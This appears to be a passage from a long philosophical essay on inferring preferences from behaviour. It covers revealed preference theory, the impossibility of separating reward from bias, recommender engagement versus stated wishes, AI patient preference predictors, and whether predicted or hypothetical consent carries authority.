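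A further objection is that, on this view, preferences cannot explain choices. If a preference for the vegetarian dish is just the choice of it, then "she chose it because she preferred it" means that she chose it because she chose it. Vredenburgh (2019), in *Unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that an explanation can succeed by bringing many cases under one pattern, without naming a cause. Vredenburgh (2023), in *Causal Explanation and Revealed Preferences*, argues further that behavioural preferences can explain causally, for instance when many different mental processes would lead to the same behaviour.

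Beck doubts that one choice could cause another. Someone who takes coffee over tea will usually also take a coin-flip for coffee over a coin-flip for tea. If we could make her hand pick up the tea without changing anything else about her, she would presumably still take the coin-flip for coffee, so the cause of both choices is something in her that we did not change. Beck borrows a second example from the philosopher Francesco Guala, in which neither Tony nor Vince gives money for the neighbourhood Christmas fair. Tony expects nobody else to give and is sorry that the fair won't happen, while Vince hates Christmas fairs. If the neighbours start giving, Tony will join them and Vince won't. Beck grants that the choice view can include this difference, as a claim about what each man would do in other circumstances. But before anyone has given anything, Tony's regret is the only sign of the difference,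 and the choice view does not explain why his regret should be evidence of anything.

### The same behaviour from three different agents

The dispute over what to call a preference has practical consequences in AI research, because developers often want a system that helps people do better than they manage alone. Such a system has to distinguish what a person wants from how well she goes about getting it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that a system cannot draw this distinction from behaviour alone.

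They describe a person as having two components. The reward R gives a value to each action in each situation. The planner p turns those values into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R), and has to infer R and p from it. Suppose a woman orders tea every morning when she could have coffee.

| | Value of tea | Value of coffee | How she chooses | What she orders |
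|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the higher value | Tea |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Takes the lower value | Tea |
| Habit only | 0 | 0 | Orders tea whatever the values | Tea |

All three descriptions fit every cup she has ever ordered. More data would not show which is right, since Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer can already predict her behaviour perfectly in every situation. But if the first is right, a helper should bring her tea; if the second is right, the helper should hide it; and if the third is right, it makes no difference. Whatever a helper does, it will fall short by at least half the largest possible shortfall on some reward that fits the person's behaviour.

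Choosing the simplest theory that fits the data, as scientists usually do, doesn't rule out the anti-rational agent or the agent with a habit, because both descriptions are among the simplest available. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a description's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Turning the rational agent into the anti-rational one takes two minus signs, one on the values and one on the rule for choosing, so their programs are almost equally long. Describing the agent with a habit takes only a program for her behaviour, and any description that reproduces her behaviour needs at least that much information.

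A realistic description would probably be longer. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what a person wants would have to include how far each such bias moves each of her choices. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step, that a realistic description is longer, but do not prove it. They also assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent a language that makes any chosen description short.

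A defender of the choice view may reply that if preferences are patterns in choice, the three agents all prefer tea and there is nothing left to discover. This reply is consistent, but it implies that nobody ever chooses against her own preferences by mistake. On this view, a habitual overspender prefers to overspend. Most people who want to infer preferences, including those who build recommenders and assistants, want to allow for such mistakes, so the theorem applies to them.

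### Assumptions that restore an answer

The most common remedy is to assume that people are roughly rational. In the standard version, the chance of choosing an option rises with its value according to the same formula that reward models use, so a woman who chooses tea over coffee 73% of the time values tea one point more. This assumption rules out both the anti-rational agent and the agent with only a habit. It works well when people's mistakes are random, but many are systematic. If someone misses her train every morning because she underestimates the walk, we would wrongly infer that she likes missing it.

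When choices have later consequences, even a perfectly rational person's behaviour does not quite determine her preferences. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains why. Suppose we add a bonus for being in each situation and subtract from each action the bonus of the situation it leads to, discounted for the delay. Over time the additions and subtractions cancel, so every course of action gains the same total and the person's best choices stay the same. Her behaviour therefore fits many different rewards, which Rawat and Rust describe as a problem that economics and machine learning share. To pick one reward, economists typically fix the value of one option in advance, for example by setting the value of doing nothing at zero.

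Researchers can also try to learn the planner, or how rewards lead to behaviour, separately. *Supervised Reward Inference* describes work from 2019 that did this using cases in which both the rewards and the behaviour were known.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) points out that methods using behaviour alone must assume a link between behaviour and reward. Learning the link instead requires a source of known rewards, and a link learned from some people may not hold for others.

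The remaining option is to collect a different kind of evidence. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a short proof that more evidence of the same kind is not enough. Suppose that two possible worlds would produce exactly the same record of a person's life, however long, but she wants a different action in each. A system that sees only the record behaves the same way in both worlds, so its chances of being right in each add up to at most one, and in at least one of them it is wrong at least half the time. It could help to get a reliable statement from the person, change her circumstances to see how she responds, or find a good reason to rule out one of the worlds.

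People judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann draw the hopeful conclusion that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as sensible behaviour. Developers could build those assumptions into a system, but could not learn them from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite evidence that judgments about wants and mistakes differ between cultures and shift within one person.

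### What people engage with and what they ask for

Social media companies rely on the assumption that behaviour shows what people want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested it on Twitter, whose ranking algorithm predicted which tweets a user would reply to, share or linger over. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users and collected, for each, the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then saw all the tweets in random order and said, for each, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

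People rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall than those in the chronological set, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated its political tweets lower, by 0.18 standard deviations, and those tweets were also angrier, by 0.75. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site when the algorithm ranks their tweets. So the ranking that kept people on the site longer was not the one whose political tweets they rated higher.

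Milli and colleagues then ranked each user's tweets by the user's own answers and kept the top ten. This selection was less angry, less partisan and less hostile to political opponents than the algorithm's. But most of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side, and most of the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed at about the same level.

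That last result may reflect the available tweets more than the users. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per user to choose from, and the algorithm had picked half of them for engagement. People might welcome polite tweets from their opponents, but Milli and colleagues note that such tweets may have been rare in so small a pool. Twitter itself could choose from far more tweets. This part of the study was also exploratory, whereas the researchers had registered the comparison between the algorithm and the chronological set in advance.

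Samuelson's defenders can fairly say that lingering over a tweet is not the kind of choice his theory is about, because the user did not compare the tweet with known alternatives at known prices. Brown similarly argues that when a flashy video holds a viewer's attention for a few seconds, the viewer has hardly decided to watch it. Brown lists six explanations for twelve seconds spent on one video, and the system would record the same twelve seconds under each. The viewer may enjoy such videos, may have no preference between this one and the one she skipped, may think it a waste of time and wish she had been shown the other, or may wish for something else entirely. She may have been hate-watching, or not watching at all because her husband had started talking to her.

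Some of these explanations involve second-order desires, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for desires about one's own desires. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want not to want it. Brown argues that recommenders work against second-order desires by design, because they learn from behaviour that is a poor guide to those desires.

Sometimes, though, second-order desires do show up in choices. Brown cites an experiment in which researchers let people set limits on their own screen time that they could not easily override. Without being paid to, 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept them through the final weeks, and use fell by 22 minutes a day. A defender of the choice view can say that the limits reveal a preference for less screen time, but the same people's scrolling reveals a preference for more. The defender then needs a rule for deciding which pattern is the preference,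 and it is hard to see where that rule could come from except a judgment about which choice better reflects what the person wants.

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, studied the conflict among young American adults. Participants had one minute to scroll through eight posts and react as they normally would. They then saw eight different posts of the same types and divided ten coins among them according to how much they wanted similar posts in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to reliable sources but did not react to them significantly more often. One participant said that liking a single conspiracy post had brought many more.

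The study can't show how common this conflict is, because the researchers wanted to interview people who experienced it and excluded four who did not. Their final sample was twenty people. They counted someone as having the conflict if she reacted to a low-quality post but gave such posts one coin or none, so the contrast in the results partly reflects how they chose the sample.

In Kim and colleagues' interviews, participants arranged a feed for one of three fictional people. These feeds resembled a ranking by popularity even less than randomly ordered feeds did. They also contained about as wide a mix of political views as the popular ranking, which seems to conflict with what Milli and colleagues found. But Milli and colleagues asked people what they wanted to see themselves, while Kim and colleagues asked what somebody else should see, using a set of posts they had deliberately balanced.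 People may favour variety more readily when choosing for others.

### From one person's choices to another's

All of the theory from Samuelson to Afriat concerns one person's record. When an economist uses the shopper's purchases to predict what she will buy at new prices, the main assumption is that her new choices will be consistent with her past ones. Much of what recommenders do relies on other people's records. As Brown explains, a social media feed depends largely on how similar users engaged with similar posts. The Google Maps model likewise uses trips that many people made to fit a shared account of what travellers want. A cyclist who hates hills more than most contributes a few of those trips at most.

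On the choice view, the patterns in other people's choices are those people's preferences. They can be evidence about what the cyclist would choose, but only if we also assume that she resembles those people in the respects that matter. The theory of revealed preference does not include that assumption. Her choices and everyone else's can all pass Afriat's test for consistency even if she wants the opposite of what they want. We have to add low rank, or some other claim about how tastes are shared. We can check that claim against any choices she has made. If she has made none, the choice view gives us no reason to attribute the others' pattern to her, however many of them there are.

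## The view that an accurate prediction respects the person

The choice view explains what preferences are but gives no reason to act on them. Defenders of the prediction view think there is a reason, because treating a person as she would want is a way of respecting her. Medical ethicists have developed this idea in detail because hospitals often have to treat patients who cannot speak for themselves and left no instructions.

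*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes such a patient. S, a married woman of 26, collapses at home in cardiac arrest, and the lack of oxygen severely damages her brain. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on artificial feeding. Her doctors ask the family whether to continue the feeding or let her die. She never wrote an advance directive (a document saying how a person wants doctors to treat them if they lose the ability to decide). Her husband and her parents strongly disagree about what she would have wanted.

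### Deciding as the patient would have decided

In many countries, whoever decides for a patient (the surrogate) should use substituted judgment, which means deciding as the patient would have decided. S's family there may not just do what they would prefer, or even what they think is best for her. In *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp (2026) distinguish two parts of this standard. The first is a counterfactual question about what the patient would choose if she were in her present circumstances but able to decide. The second is the normative claim that the surrogate ought to make that choice.

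The two parts need separate support. S's husband and parents disagree about the first, whether she would have refused the feeding. Even if they agreed that she would have, they could still argue about whether that should decide the matter. People usually support the second, normative part by pointing out that S once ran her own life. As Wilkinson and colleagues explain, people have a stake in their own future and hope that others will follow their wishes if they can no longer decide. So the earlier S plausibly has a right to govern what happens to her now.

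Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, describe a widely accepted order of standards for making decisions on a patient's behalf. Wishes the patient expressed in advance come first. Without them, surrogates should go by what she would presumably have wanted, given her values and past choices. They should turn to her best interests, meaning what would benefit her most, only if she never had capacity or nobody knows anything about her values. Most patients leave no instructions, so surrogates usually have to presume what the patient would have wanted. They are often wrong, in some studies almost as often as if they had guessed at random, and many find the responsibility distressing.

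### Predicting from a survey or from a life

Rid and Wendler (2014), in *Treatment Decision Making for Incapacitated Patients*, proposed a patient preference predictor, a statistical model based on other people's survey answers. A representative sample of adults would answer 110 to 130 questions. About 80 of these concern the respondents themselves, including their age, education, religion, attitude to death and experience of hospitals. Others describe 10 to 20 medical situations and ask whether the respondent would want treatment, and how strongly. Each description covers how impaired the patient's thinking is, how burdensome the treatment is, what condition it might leave her in, how likely each outcome is and how long it would last.

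Rid and Wendler give the example of a 57-year-old woman with a college education who is unconscious after a head injury. She has less than a 1% chance of recovering enough to reason, remember and communicate. The model would predict her choice from her characteristics and how such characteristics affect what people want in similar circumstances. Doctors and relatives would consult it only if they did not know what she wanted and it was unclear which treatment would be best for her.

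Rid and Wendler acknowledge that the model may be least reliable for the patients who most need it, because people who refuse to think about death are unlikely to leave instructions and may also refuse to take part in the survey. If the wishes of those who refuse also differ from everyone else's, the survey data are missing not at random, like the film ratings that people never gave. Relatives may also have to supply some of the patient's characteristics, and a religious daughter may overestimate how religious her mother was.

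Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised version. Developers would fine-tune a language model, training it further on the patient's own emails, blog posts, social media activity and medical records so that its answers come to reflect them. While she was well, she could add to this material by answering questions about imagined illnesses or by playing games that make her trade one value against another. After she lost capacity, her relatives could contribute what they knew. The model would predict which treatment she would want, how much she would want her family involved, and how certain she would be about both.

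The survey might suggest that most young women like S would refuse artificial feeding, while her writing suggests that she would want it. Earp and colleagues say that, with enough material about a patient, the personalised predictor would work even if she were unlike other people of her background. That seems too strong, because S may never have written about feeding tubes, and a model that infers her choice from her other writing must have learned from other people's text how such remarks relate to such choices. Both predictors therefore produce imputed preferences, although the personalised one relies much more on the patient's data.

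### Why accuracy would matter morally

The argument for using a predictor starts from a standard hospitals already accept, that a surrogate should choose what the patient would have chosen. S's surrogate meets this standard only by identifying her choice correctly. A husband who tries sincerely but gets it wrong imposes on his wife something she would have refused. Wilkinson and colleagues question whether substituted judgment meaningfully respects patients if surrogates' decisions match the patients' wishes so poorly. So if doctors and relatives would be right more often with a predictor, using it would, other things being equal, respect more patients.

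This is a strong argument against anyone who accepts a relative's guess but rejects a more accurate prediction, though it has no force against someone who rejects substituted judgment altogether. The phrase "other things being equal" also allows objections to how the predictor works, what it costs and how it affects families.

In 2024, Earp and colleagues wrote that their predictor need only be somewhat more accurate than surrogates to be useful. Critics replied that it would also have to justify the cost of building it, protecting the data and training staff. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues concede that the case is strongest if the gain in accuracy is significant, but add that a predictor no better than a relative could still help patients who have no relatives. They had not yet finished their own prototype,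 but another team's early system, which used a different method, had performed about as well as surrogates typically do.

Many people seem to want a predictor to help decide their treatment if they lose capacity. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) reviews a survey of 1,169 people who imagined losing capacity in a car accident. Of these, 78.9% would want a predictor to play a part in the decision and 15.2% would not. Only 7% wanted doctors to follow the prediction even if the family objected. The result supports offering predictors to people in advance. It is less helpful for deciding whether to use one for an unconscious patient who was never asked, since she may be among the 15% who would not want it.

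The role of the prediction therefore matters as well as its accuracy. Funer and Hempeler list three roles that Rid and Wendler considered. The prediction could be an aid to discussion, a default that applies unless the surrogate objects, or a default that applies unless there is a compelling reason to think it contradicts the patient's values. The argument from accuracy would support the third role if predictors became much more accurate than relatives, but almost everyone who defends predictors recommends something weaker.

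### A correlation is not her reason

Suppose a devout woman of 81 would refuse a ventilator because of her faith, and a predictor forecasts the refusal mainly from her age. The forecast is correct, but she may never have thought of her age as a reason to refuse anything, and she might resent the suggestion. In *Messy autonomy*, the philosopher Stephen John (2018) calls reliance on predictors in life-or-death cases "ethically troubling". Earp and colleagues attribute to him the strictest version of this objection, that anyone deciding for a patient should use only the reasons, values and evidence the patient would have taken into account.

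Defenders of the predictor reply that it uses her age as evidence of what she would choose, not as a reason for choosing it. Predicting from her age that she would refuse a ventilator does not imply that old people should refuse one, or that her age leaves her no choice. They add that she will live or die with the treatment, not with the reasoning behind it. Suppose that one method uses only patients' letters and is right for 60 patients in 100, while another also uses age and postcode and is right for 80. Choosing the first method out of respect would mean going against the wishes of 20 more patients in every 100, and it is unlikely that most of them would be grateful.

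Earp and colleagues also accuse some critics of a double standard. If a relative knows from a recent conversation what the patient wants, nobody insists that the relative also understand why. This is a good answer to critics who say that a machine cannot respect patients because it cannot appreciate their reasons. It does not answer the complaint about age, because the relative in the example is passing on what the patient said. A closer comparison would be a son who reasons that people of his mother's generation hate to be a burden. Relatives surely do reason like this, and we do not usually call it disrespectful, although we might if it were their only evidence.

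Some patients care how others work out their preferences, and Mainz (2022) bases an objection on this in *The Patient preference predictor and the objection from higher-order preferences*. A patient may strongly prefer that nobody infer her preferences from her demographic group or her old social media posts. Defenders who say that we should give people what they want can hardly dismiss this preference, since it is one of the things she wants. Earp and colleagues suggest letting people refuse the predictor, or particular sources of data, in advance. They also hope that the predictor could infer such objections from a patient's data. But if she objected to anyone searching her emails, searching them to discover her objection would already have gone against her wishes.

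*Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German anaesthesiologists and internists, suggests that doctors may disagree about prediction because they mean different things by autonomy. If autonomy is sovereignty, or making the decision oneself, neither a prediction nor a decision by relatives does anything for an unconscious patient's autonomy. If autonomy is authenticity, meaning that decisions fit the patient's own preferences, a better prediction can help. The view that an accurate prediction respects the person depends on this second meaning. The philosopher David Enoch draws a similar distinction in his work on hypothetical consent.

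### Unhelpful or unnecessary

The personalised predictor (P4) was a response to critics who wanted decisions to reflect the patient's own values. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that it fails by that standard. If the patient's records contain evidence of her values that bears on the decision, people can read it for themselves, so the predictor is unnecessary. If the records contain no such evidence, the predictor is unhelpful, because the language model will fill the gap with patterns from other people's text.

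Marchegiani imagines Alice, who is unconscious and brain-damaged after a car crash and would be completely paralysed if she survived. In one version of the case, she had messaged a close friend a month earlier that she could think of nothing worse than being paralysed, severely brain-damaged and attached to a machine. A fine-tuned model might correctly predict that she would refuse life support, but her family would learn more from reading the message. They would see that it was recent and that she was confiding in a friend during a long, thoughtful conversation. In another version, her records contain nothing relevant, yet the model still produces a confident answer, perhaps in her writing style.

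Alice's records might also conflict. For most of her life she belonged to a church that considers it a sin to withdraw life support from paralysed people, and she often repeated its teaching. Recently she has confided doubts to a friend, but she still tells her family what they expect to hear because she fears their judgment. The model will tend to reproduce her old view because it appears most often. Developers can give some sources extra weight in training, but this would not help much here, since both views appear in recent private conversations.

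Marchegiani would replace the predictor with a search tool that finds relevant passages in the patient's records and shows them word for word, with their dates and sources. The family and doctors would then weigh the evidence for and against treatment. The main drawback is the loss of privacy, because the tool could show Alice's family an affair she had hidden from them, or a friend's secret. A predictor's output might only indirectly suggest such things.

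The dilemma leaves out an intermediate case. Alice's records might contain no statement about life support but hundreds of small remarks about independence, pain and being a nuisance to others. Her family could learn little from any single remark and might find a full list too long to interpret, but together the remarks could be good evidence. People use statistical models for this kind of material. Marchegiani's second point also assumes that relying on other people's patterns is a fault. This point is a problem for Earp and colleagues, who offered personalisation as an answer to the critics, but Rid and Wendler rely on such patterns openly.

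The criticism about hidden sources is harder to answer. Earp and colleagues note that a language model can give reasons for its prediction, such as an email in which the patient said she would never want to live in a certain condition. The family could then consider whether that was a good reason. But according to Marchegiani, there is no reliable way to trace a fine-tuned model's answer to a particular item in its training data. Someone would have to find the email to confirm that it exists, and even then couldn't tell whether it influenced the answer.

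### Recording wishes in advance

Funer and Hempeler want fewer patients to end up in S's position. They argue that developers should put at least as much effort into helping people state their wishes while they can as into predicting them, and they give two reasons for preferring a stated wish. The first is that it is stronger evidence, since the patient actually formed the preference. The second is that stating a wish is also an act. They quote the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who wrote that advance directives are "performative, not merely evidentiary". By signing one, a person makes a decision about her future care and authorises others to carry it out. Coyne draws the same distinction between evidence and authority for the judgments used in AI training. It implies that even a perfect prediction of what S would have signed would lack the authority of her signature.

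Funer and Hempeler describe apps and websites that explain treatments, simulate possible futures, and store the resulting document where doctors can find it. Earp and colleagues answer that decades of campaigns have persuaded too few people to plan ahead. They also cite a review that found no evidence that such planning affects end-of-life decisions or makes care more likely to match patients' goals. Funer and Hempeler accept that results have been mixed, but think this shows the need for better tools.

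The two proposals can be combined. Other commentators have suggested that a predictor could draft an advance directive for a healthy person to correct and sign. She could reject bad inferences, and the directive would carry her authority, though less of it if she signed without reading. Funer and Hempeler also warn that AI tools may steer people towards particular choices. This approach does not help a patient who is already unconscious, but Funer and Hempeler agree that predictors could be valuable for such a patient.

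### What she would choose and what she valued

A person's choices do not always reflect her values. The philosopher Ben Schwan asked whether the predictor should aim at the choice the patient would actually make or the one that best fits her fundamental commitments. Earp and colleagues chose the second. For example, they say doctors should not withhold intravenous drugs from an unconscious patient just because a morbid fear of needles would have made her refuse them.

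The needle example is easy because an unconscious patient will not feel the fear. Suppose instead that she would have refused a treatment out of stubborn pride, against her own deeper values. If she were awake and competent, doctors would have to accept her refusal. If they treat her once she is unconscious and justify this as respect for her, they give her less control than she had before.

Earp and colleagues expect the two targets to coincide in most cases. Where they differ, the predictor has to estimate an idealised preference, and its developers need a theory of which motives belong to the patient's real values and which are lapses. She may not have shared that theory. Earp and colleagues have replaced the first part of substituted judgment, the question of what she would choose, with a question that is partly about what she ought to have chosen, given her values.

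### Children and the selves they will become

Wilkinson and colleagues ask whether prediction could serve the same purpose for children, who may have no settled past preferences to predict. Their main example is Hannah, a 12-year-old with heart failure, whose story comes from a British case that made the news in 2008. She will probably die within months without a transplant. She understands this, but she refuses the operation and wants to go home. The real Hannah later changed her mind and had the transplant, and at 18 she said she was glad. Suppose her doctors could have used a predictor to learn this in advance.

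On the usual view, if Hannah had an adult's capacity to decide, the prediction would not entitle anyone to overrule her. Competent adults may refuse treatment even if everyone is certain they will regret it. Doctors could tell her about the prediction and let her think it over. Some people would give an adolescent's autonomy less weight than an adult's, and might then use the prediction to justify treating her.

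Most children lack full capacity now but will have it later. Wilkinson and colleagues think prediction would be most useful for this group, but they argue that even here it can't support substituted judgment. An unconscious adult has an earlier self who formed values and had a claim to govern her own future, whereas a child has only a future self, who does not exist yet and has no authority to decide for her. If Hannah's doctors forced a transplant on her because an older Hannah would want it, they would be acting on the authority of someone who would exist only because they had forced it.

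The decision can also change the preference. An adolescent may come to see a treatment as part of who she is, and be glad of it for that reason. If she would also have been glad to go without it, predictions that she would be glad either way could both be accurate, and neither would help her doctors choose. In other cases a patient will regret whatever happens. Hannah may have felt free to change her mind because her doctors had accepted her refusal, and she might have kept resenting a transplant they forced on her. If she had died at 13, she would have had no later opinion to predict.

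Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that a child's predicted preferences matter as evidence about her best interests. An older Hannah would know a lot about how she copes with adversity and what makes her life worth living. But she could be wrong about what was good for her if, for instance, she came to believe that vaccines do more harm than good. It is also harder to justify using the predictor for a child on the grounds that it is accurate. For an adult, we can ask whether it identifies her wishes more often than her relatives do. But parents and doctors deciding for a child are trying to work out what is best for her, so a predictor that was right about her future wishes 80% of the time would not necessarily improve their decisions.

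Wilkinson and colleagues would give predicted future preferences no formal role for children who will never have capacity. Comparing these children with adults suggests that a prediction about an adult has authority because she once had values of her own and a right to live by them, not because it is accurate. Accuracy matters because it helps others continue to follow those values on her behalf.

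### Why the unconscious adult is a favourable case

Nobody can ask S what she wants. If her doctors refuse to use a prediction, she still has no say, and the decision goes to someone else who must also guess. A film site that prefers not to guess its members' preferences can ask them.

Somebody must also decide whether to keep feeding S. Where medical opinion favours neither option, as in the cases Rid and Wendler consider, there is no obviously safe default. A company that is unsure what its users want, by contrast, can often leave things as they are until it finds out.

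The decision is also for S's own benefit, at least in principle, but hospitals could break this condition more easily than the others. Refolo and colleagues found that supporters of predictors count lower healthcare costs among the benefits. They also describe a study of 26 experienced surrogates. Twenty-one favoured using predictors, but one concern raised in the study was that hospitals might use them to limit expensive treatment. Rid and Wendler accept that relatives, doctors and managers could manipulate a predictor for their own ends, but point out that relatives can already decide in their own interest without one. If a hospital stopped feeding S to free her bed, it would not be acting for her sake, even if it had accurately predicted that she would have agreed.

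## The view that only a person's own consent gives authority

Even an accurate prediction that S would have refused artificial feeding is not a refusal. Defenders of the consent view can accept that such predictions are often right and useful, but they must explain what her own refusal would have added.

### A power that works only when someone uses it

Philosophers describe consent as a normative power, an ability to change what other people may do to you by deciding that they may. Suppose a friend asks to borrow your car. Renzo (2022), in *Defective Normative Powers*, explains that by saying yes you waive a right and so release him from his duty not to take the car. Taking it might still be wrong for another reason, such as your family badly needing it, but he no longer wrongs you by taking it without permission. If he never asks and you never offer, he still has that duty, even if you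 would have said yes.

Renzo thinks people have the power to give permission because it gives them control over their own lives. If you lacked it, a surgeon would wrong you by operating on you, and a neighbour would wrong you by coming in to water your plants. Giving permission can also matter even when you don't care about the outcome. You might offer your friend your car as a sign of friendship and not care whether he drives it. If he has already taken it because he correctly predicted that you would offer, you have lost the chance to offer it.

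Philosophers disagree about what a person must do to consent. Some think she has to communicate her decision, or at least try to, while others think she only has to waive the right in her own mind. Bolinger, in *Moral Risk & Communicating Consent*, illustrates the second position with the example of a borrowed mug. If the owner has silently consented, a colleague who borrows the mug does nothing impermissible, though he is still to blame unless he had good reason to think she had consented.

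This position might leave room for prediction, but only where the person has already made a decision that a good enough predictor could detect without an announcement. Renzo's own account leaves similar room, because full consent on that account requires a certain state of mind in one person and sensitivity to it in the other, but no communication. S had probably never thought about feeding tubes, so there was probably no decision to detect. Similarly, a member of a film site has decided nothing about a film she has never heard of.

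Consenting is also different from having a preference. Renzo imagines a parent who sees on a security camera that an estranged son is about to take money from the parent's car. The parent can silently consent, so that the son does not become a thief, or can withhold consent and keep whatever claims a victim of theft has. We could know exactly how much the parent wants the son to have the money and still not know whether the parent has consented.

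### Why a hypothetical contract does not bind

The philosopher John Rawls argued that people who did not know their own talents, tastes or convictions would agree to two principles of justice. In *The Original Position* (1973), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin wrote that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all" and asked why such an agreement should matter to people who never made it.

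In one of Dworkin's examples, two people playing poker discover in the middle of a hand that the deck is a card short. One wants to abandon the hand, but the other refuses because he is about to win. He would certainly have agreed to abandon any such hand if someone had proposed this before the game. Dworkin thinks this hypothetical agreement only draws attention to the real argument, that abandoning the hand is fair. If the player could show that it was unfair, his hypothetical agreement would not count against him.

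In another example, the owner of a painting would have sold it for $100 on Monday, but on Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. Nobody may force him to sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because he would have agreed on Monday. A profile built from someone's past behaviour can go wrong in the same way, by accurately predicting what she would have accepted before she learned something important.

Dworkin makes an exception for a man whom a doctor finds unconscious and bleeding. If the man would have agreed to a transfusion, that helps to justify giving him one, even if he later converts to a religion that forbids transfusions and he condemns the doctor. Dworkin argues that the man's will was inclined towards the transfusion at the time and in the circumstances in which the doctor acted, so he lost nothing by not being consulted.

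### Whether the person's reasons do all the work

Dworkin's exception leaves unclear what the man's hypothetical consent adds. He would presumably have consented because he wanted to live, and that desire already seems a good reason to treat him. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, develops this into what he calls the transitivity argument. Applied to an unconscious patient who needs blood, the argument is as follows.

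1. The transfusion is permissible in virtue of the fact that she would consent to it.
2. She would consent in virtue of certain underlying reasons, such as her wish to go on living.
3. If one thing holds in virtue of a second, and the second in virtue of a third, then the first holds in virtue of the third.
4. So the transfusion is permissible in virtue of her underlying reasons.
5. So her hypothetical consent does no work in justifying it.

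If the argument succeeds, a prediction of what someone would agree to is at most evidence about other considerations. It could still be useful evidence, since predicting a patient's answer may be easier than weighing all the considerations behind it.

Enoch thinks the second premise is hard to reject. We ask what the patient would say if she were conscious, or informed, because those conditions would let her respond to the relevant reasons, so it would be odd if her answer had no basis. Rejecting the third premise also has a drawback, although Enoch notices a possible ambiguity in it. A patient's motives might cause her to consent without being good reasons for a transfusion. If so, "in virtue of" means different things in the first two premises.

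His main reply accepts the first four steps but denies that the fifth follows. Suppose a biological process requires a substance to be soluble in water, and any of several physical structures would make it soluble. The substance's particular structure explains its solubility, but the solubility better explains the process, because any of the other structures would have worked too. Similarly, the patient might consent because she fears death, trusts doctors, feels a duty to her family or wants to finish a philosophy paper. If the transfusion is permissible in all these cases, and only because she would consent, then her hypothetical consent matters even though something else explains it.

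This reply works better for some hypothetical conditions than for others. When we ask what a patient would say if she were awake, her reasons often don't matter to us. But asking what a citizen would accept if he were rational may already involve asking which reasons are good, and his consent then adds little. The same is true of idealised preferences, which already depend on somebody's theory of good deliberation.

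### Two patients who would both refuse

To show that hypothetical consent sometimes matters, Enoch compares two unconscious patients who need blood to survive. One is a Christian Scientist whose faith commits her to refusing a transfusion. The other would refuse because he is afraid of needles. Enoch thinks doctors may treat the second patient. He is unsure whether they may treat the first, but he is confident treating her is morally more troubling.

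Predicting what the two patients would say if they were awake would not distinguish them, since both would say no. Asking what they would say if they were rational doesn't help either, because we can suppose that perfect rationality would remove her faith as well as his fear. We can also suppose that she would not mind afterwards, perhaps because her religion forbids accepting blood but does not regard having received it as bad. There still seems to be a difference between the patients.

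Enoch's explanation is that her refusal is part of who she takes herself to be. She wants to refuse and wants to be a person who refuses. The man may see his fear as something that happens to him and would gladly be rid of it. Treating her against her faith is therefore an assault on her self in a way that treating him is not. When he loses consciousness, the main obstacle to treating him disappears because nobody has to hold him down, whereas her commitment remains when she loses consciousness.

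Enoch answers the objection that deep commitments make hypothetical consent superfluous by arguing that the two are closely connected, because a commitment consists partly in how someone would choose. He considers a Christian Scientist who believes as firmly as anyone but would give in and ask for blood if he were awake and facing death. This patient's commitments favour leaving him untreated, while his hypothetical consent favours treating him. Enoch says he does not know what doctors should do, but he thinks this patient differs both from a believer who would hold firm and from someone with no such belief. If Enoch is right, a predictor that reported only the patient's choice, or only his values, would leave out something that matters.

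### Living by your values and having the last word

The patients' cases concern what Enoch calls nonalienation. *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* (Enoch, 2020) defines it as having a matter settled by your own values or deep commitments, and contrasts it with sovereignty, which is having the last word.

He illustrates sovereignty with a family dinner at which his daughter, worried about his health, won't pass him the salt. He explains that he understands the risk, that it is his body, and that he wants the salt. If she still refuses, she violates his autonomy, even though salt has nothing to do with his deep commitments. She could not justify her refusal by pointing out that he would have decided differently under other conditions, because the decision was his and he had made it.

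Enoch concludes that hypothetical consent can sometimes substitute for actual consent where nonalienation is at stake, but never where sovereignty is. This would explain why people's intuitions about hypothetical consent conflict. An unconscious patient cannot have the last word, so what matters for her is mostly whether the treatment fits her commitments. In sex and politics, Enoch thinks, sovereignty matters so much that no claim about what someone would have agreed to could replace her agreement. A dictatorship would deny its subjects sovereignty even if its every policy suited their deepest values.

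On this view, an accurate prediction of a person's preferences can show what fits her commitments, but it does not count as her consent. If a film site charges a member's card because it correctly predicts that she would gladly pay, it has made a decision that was hers to make.

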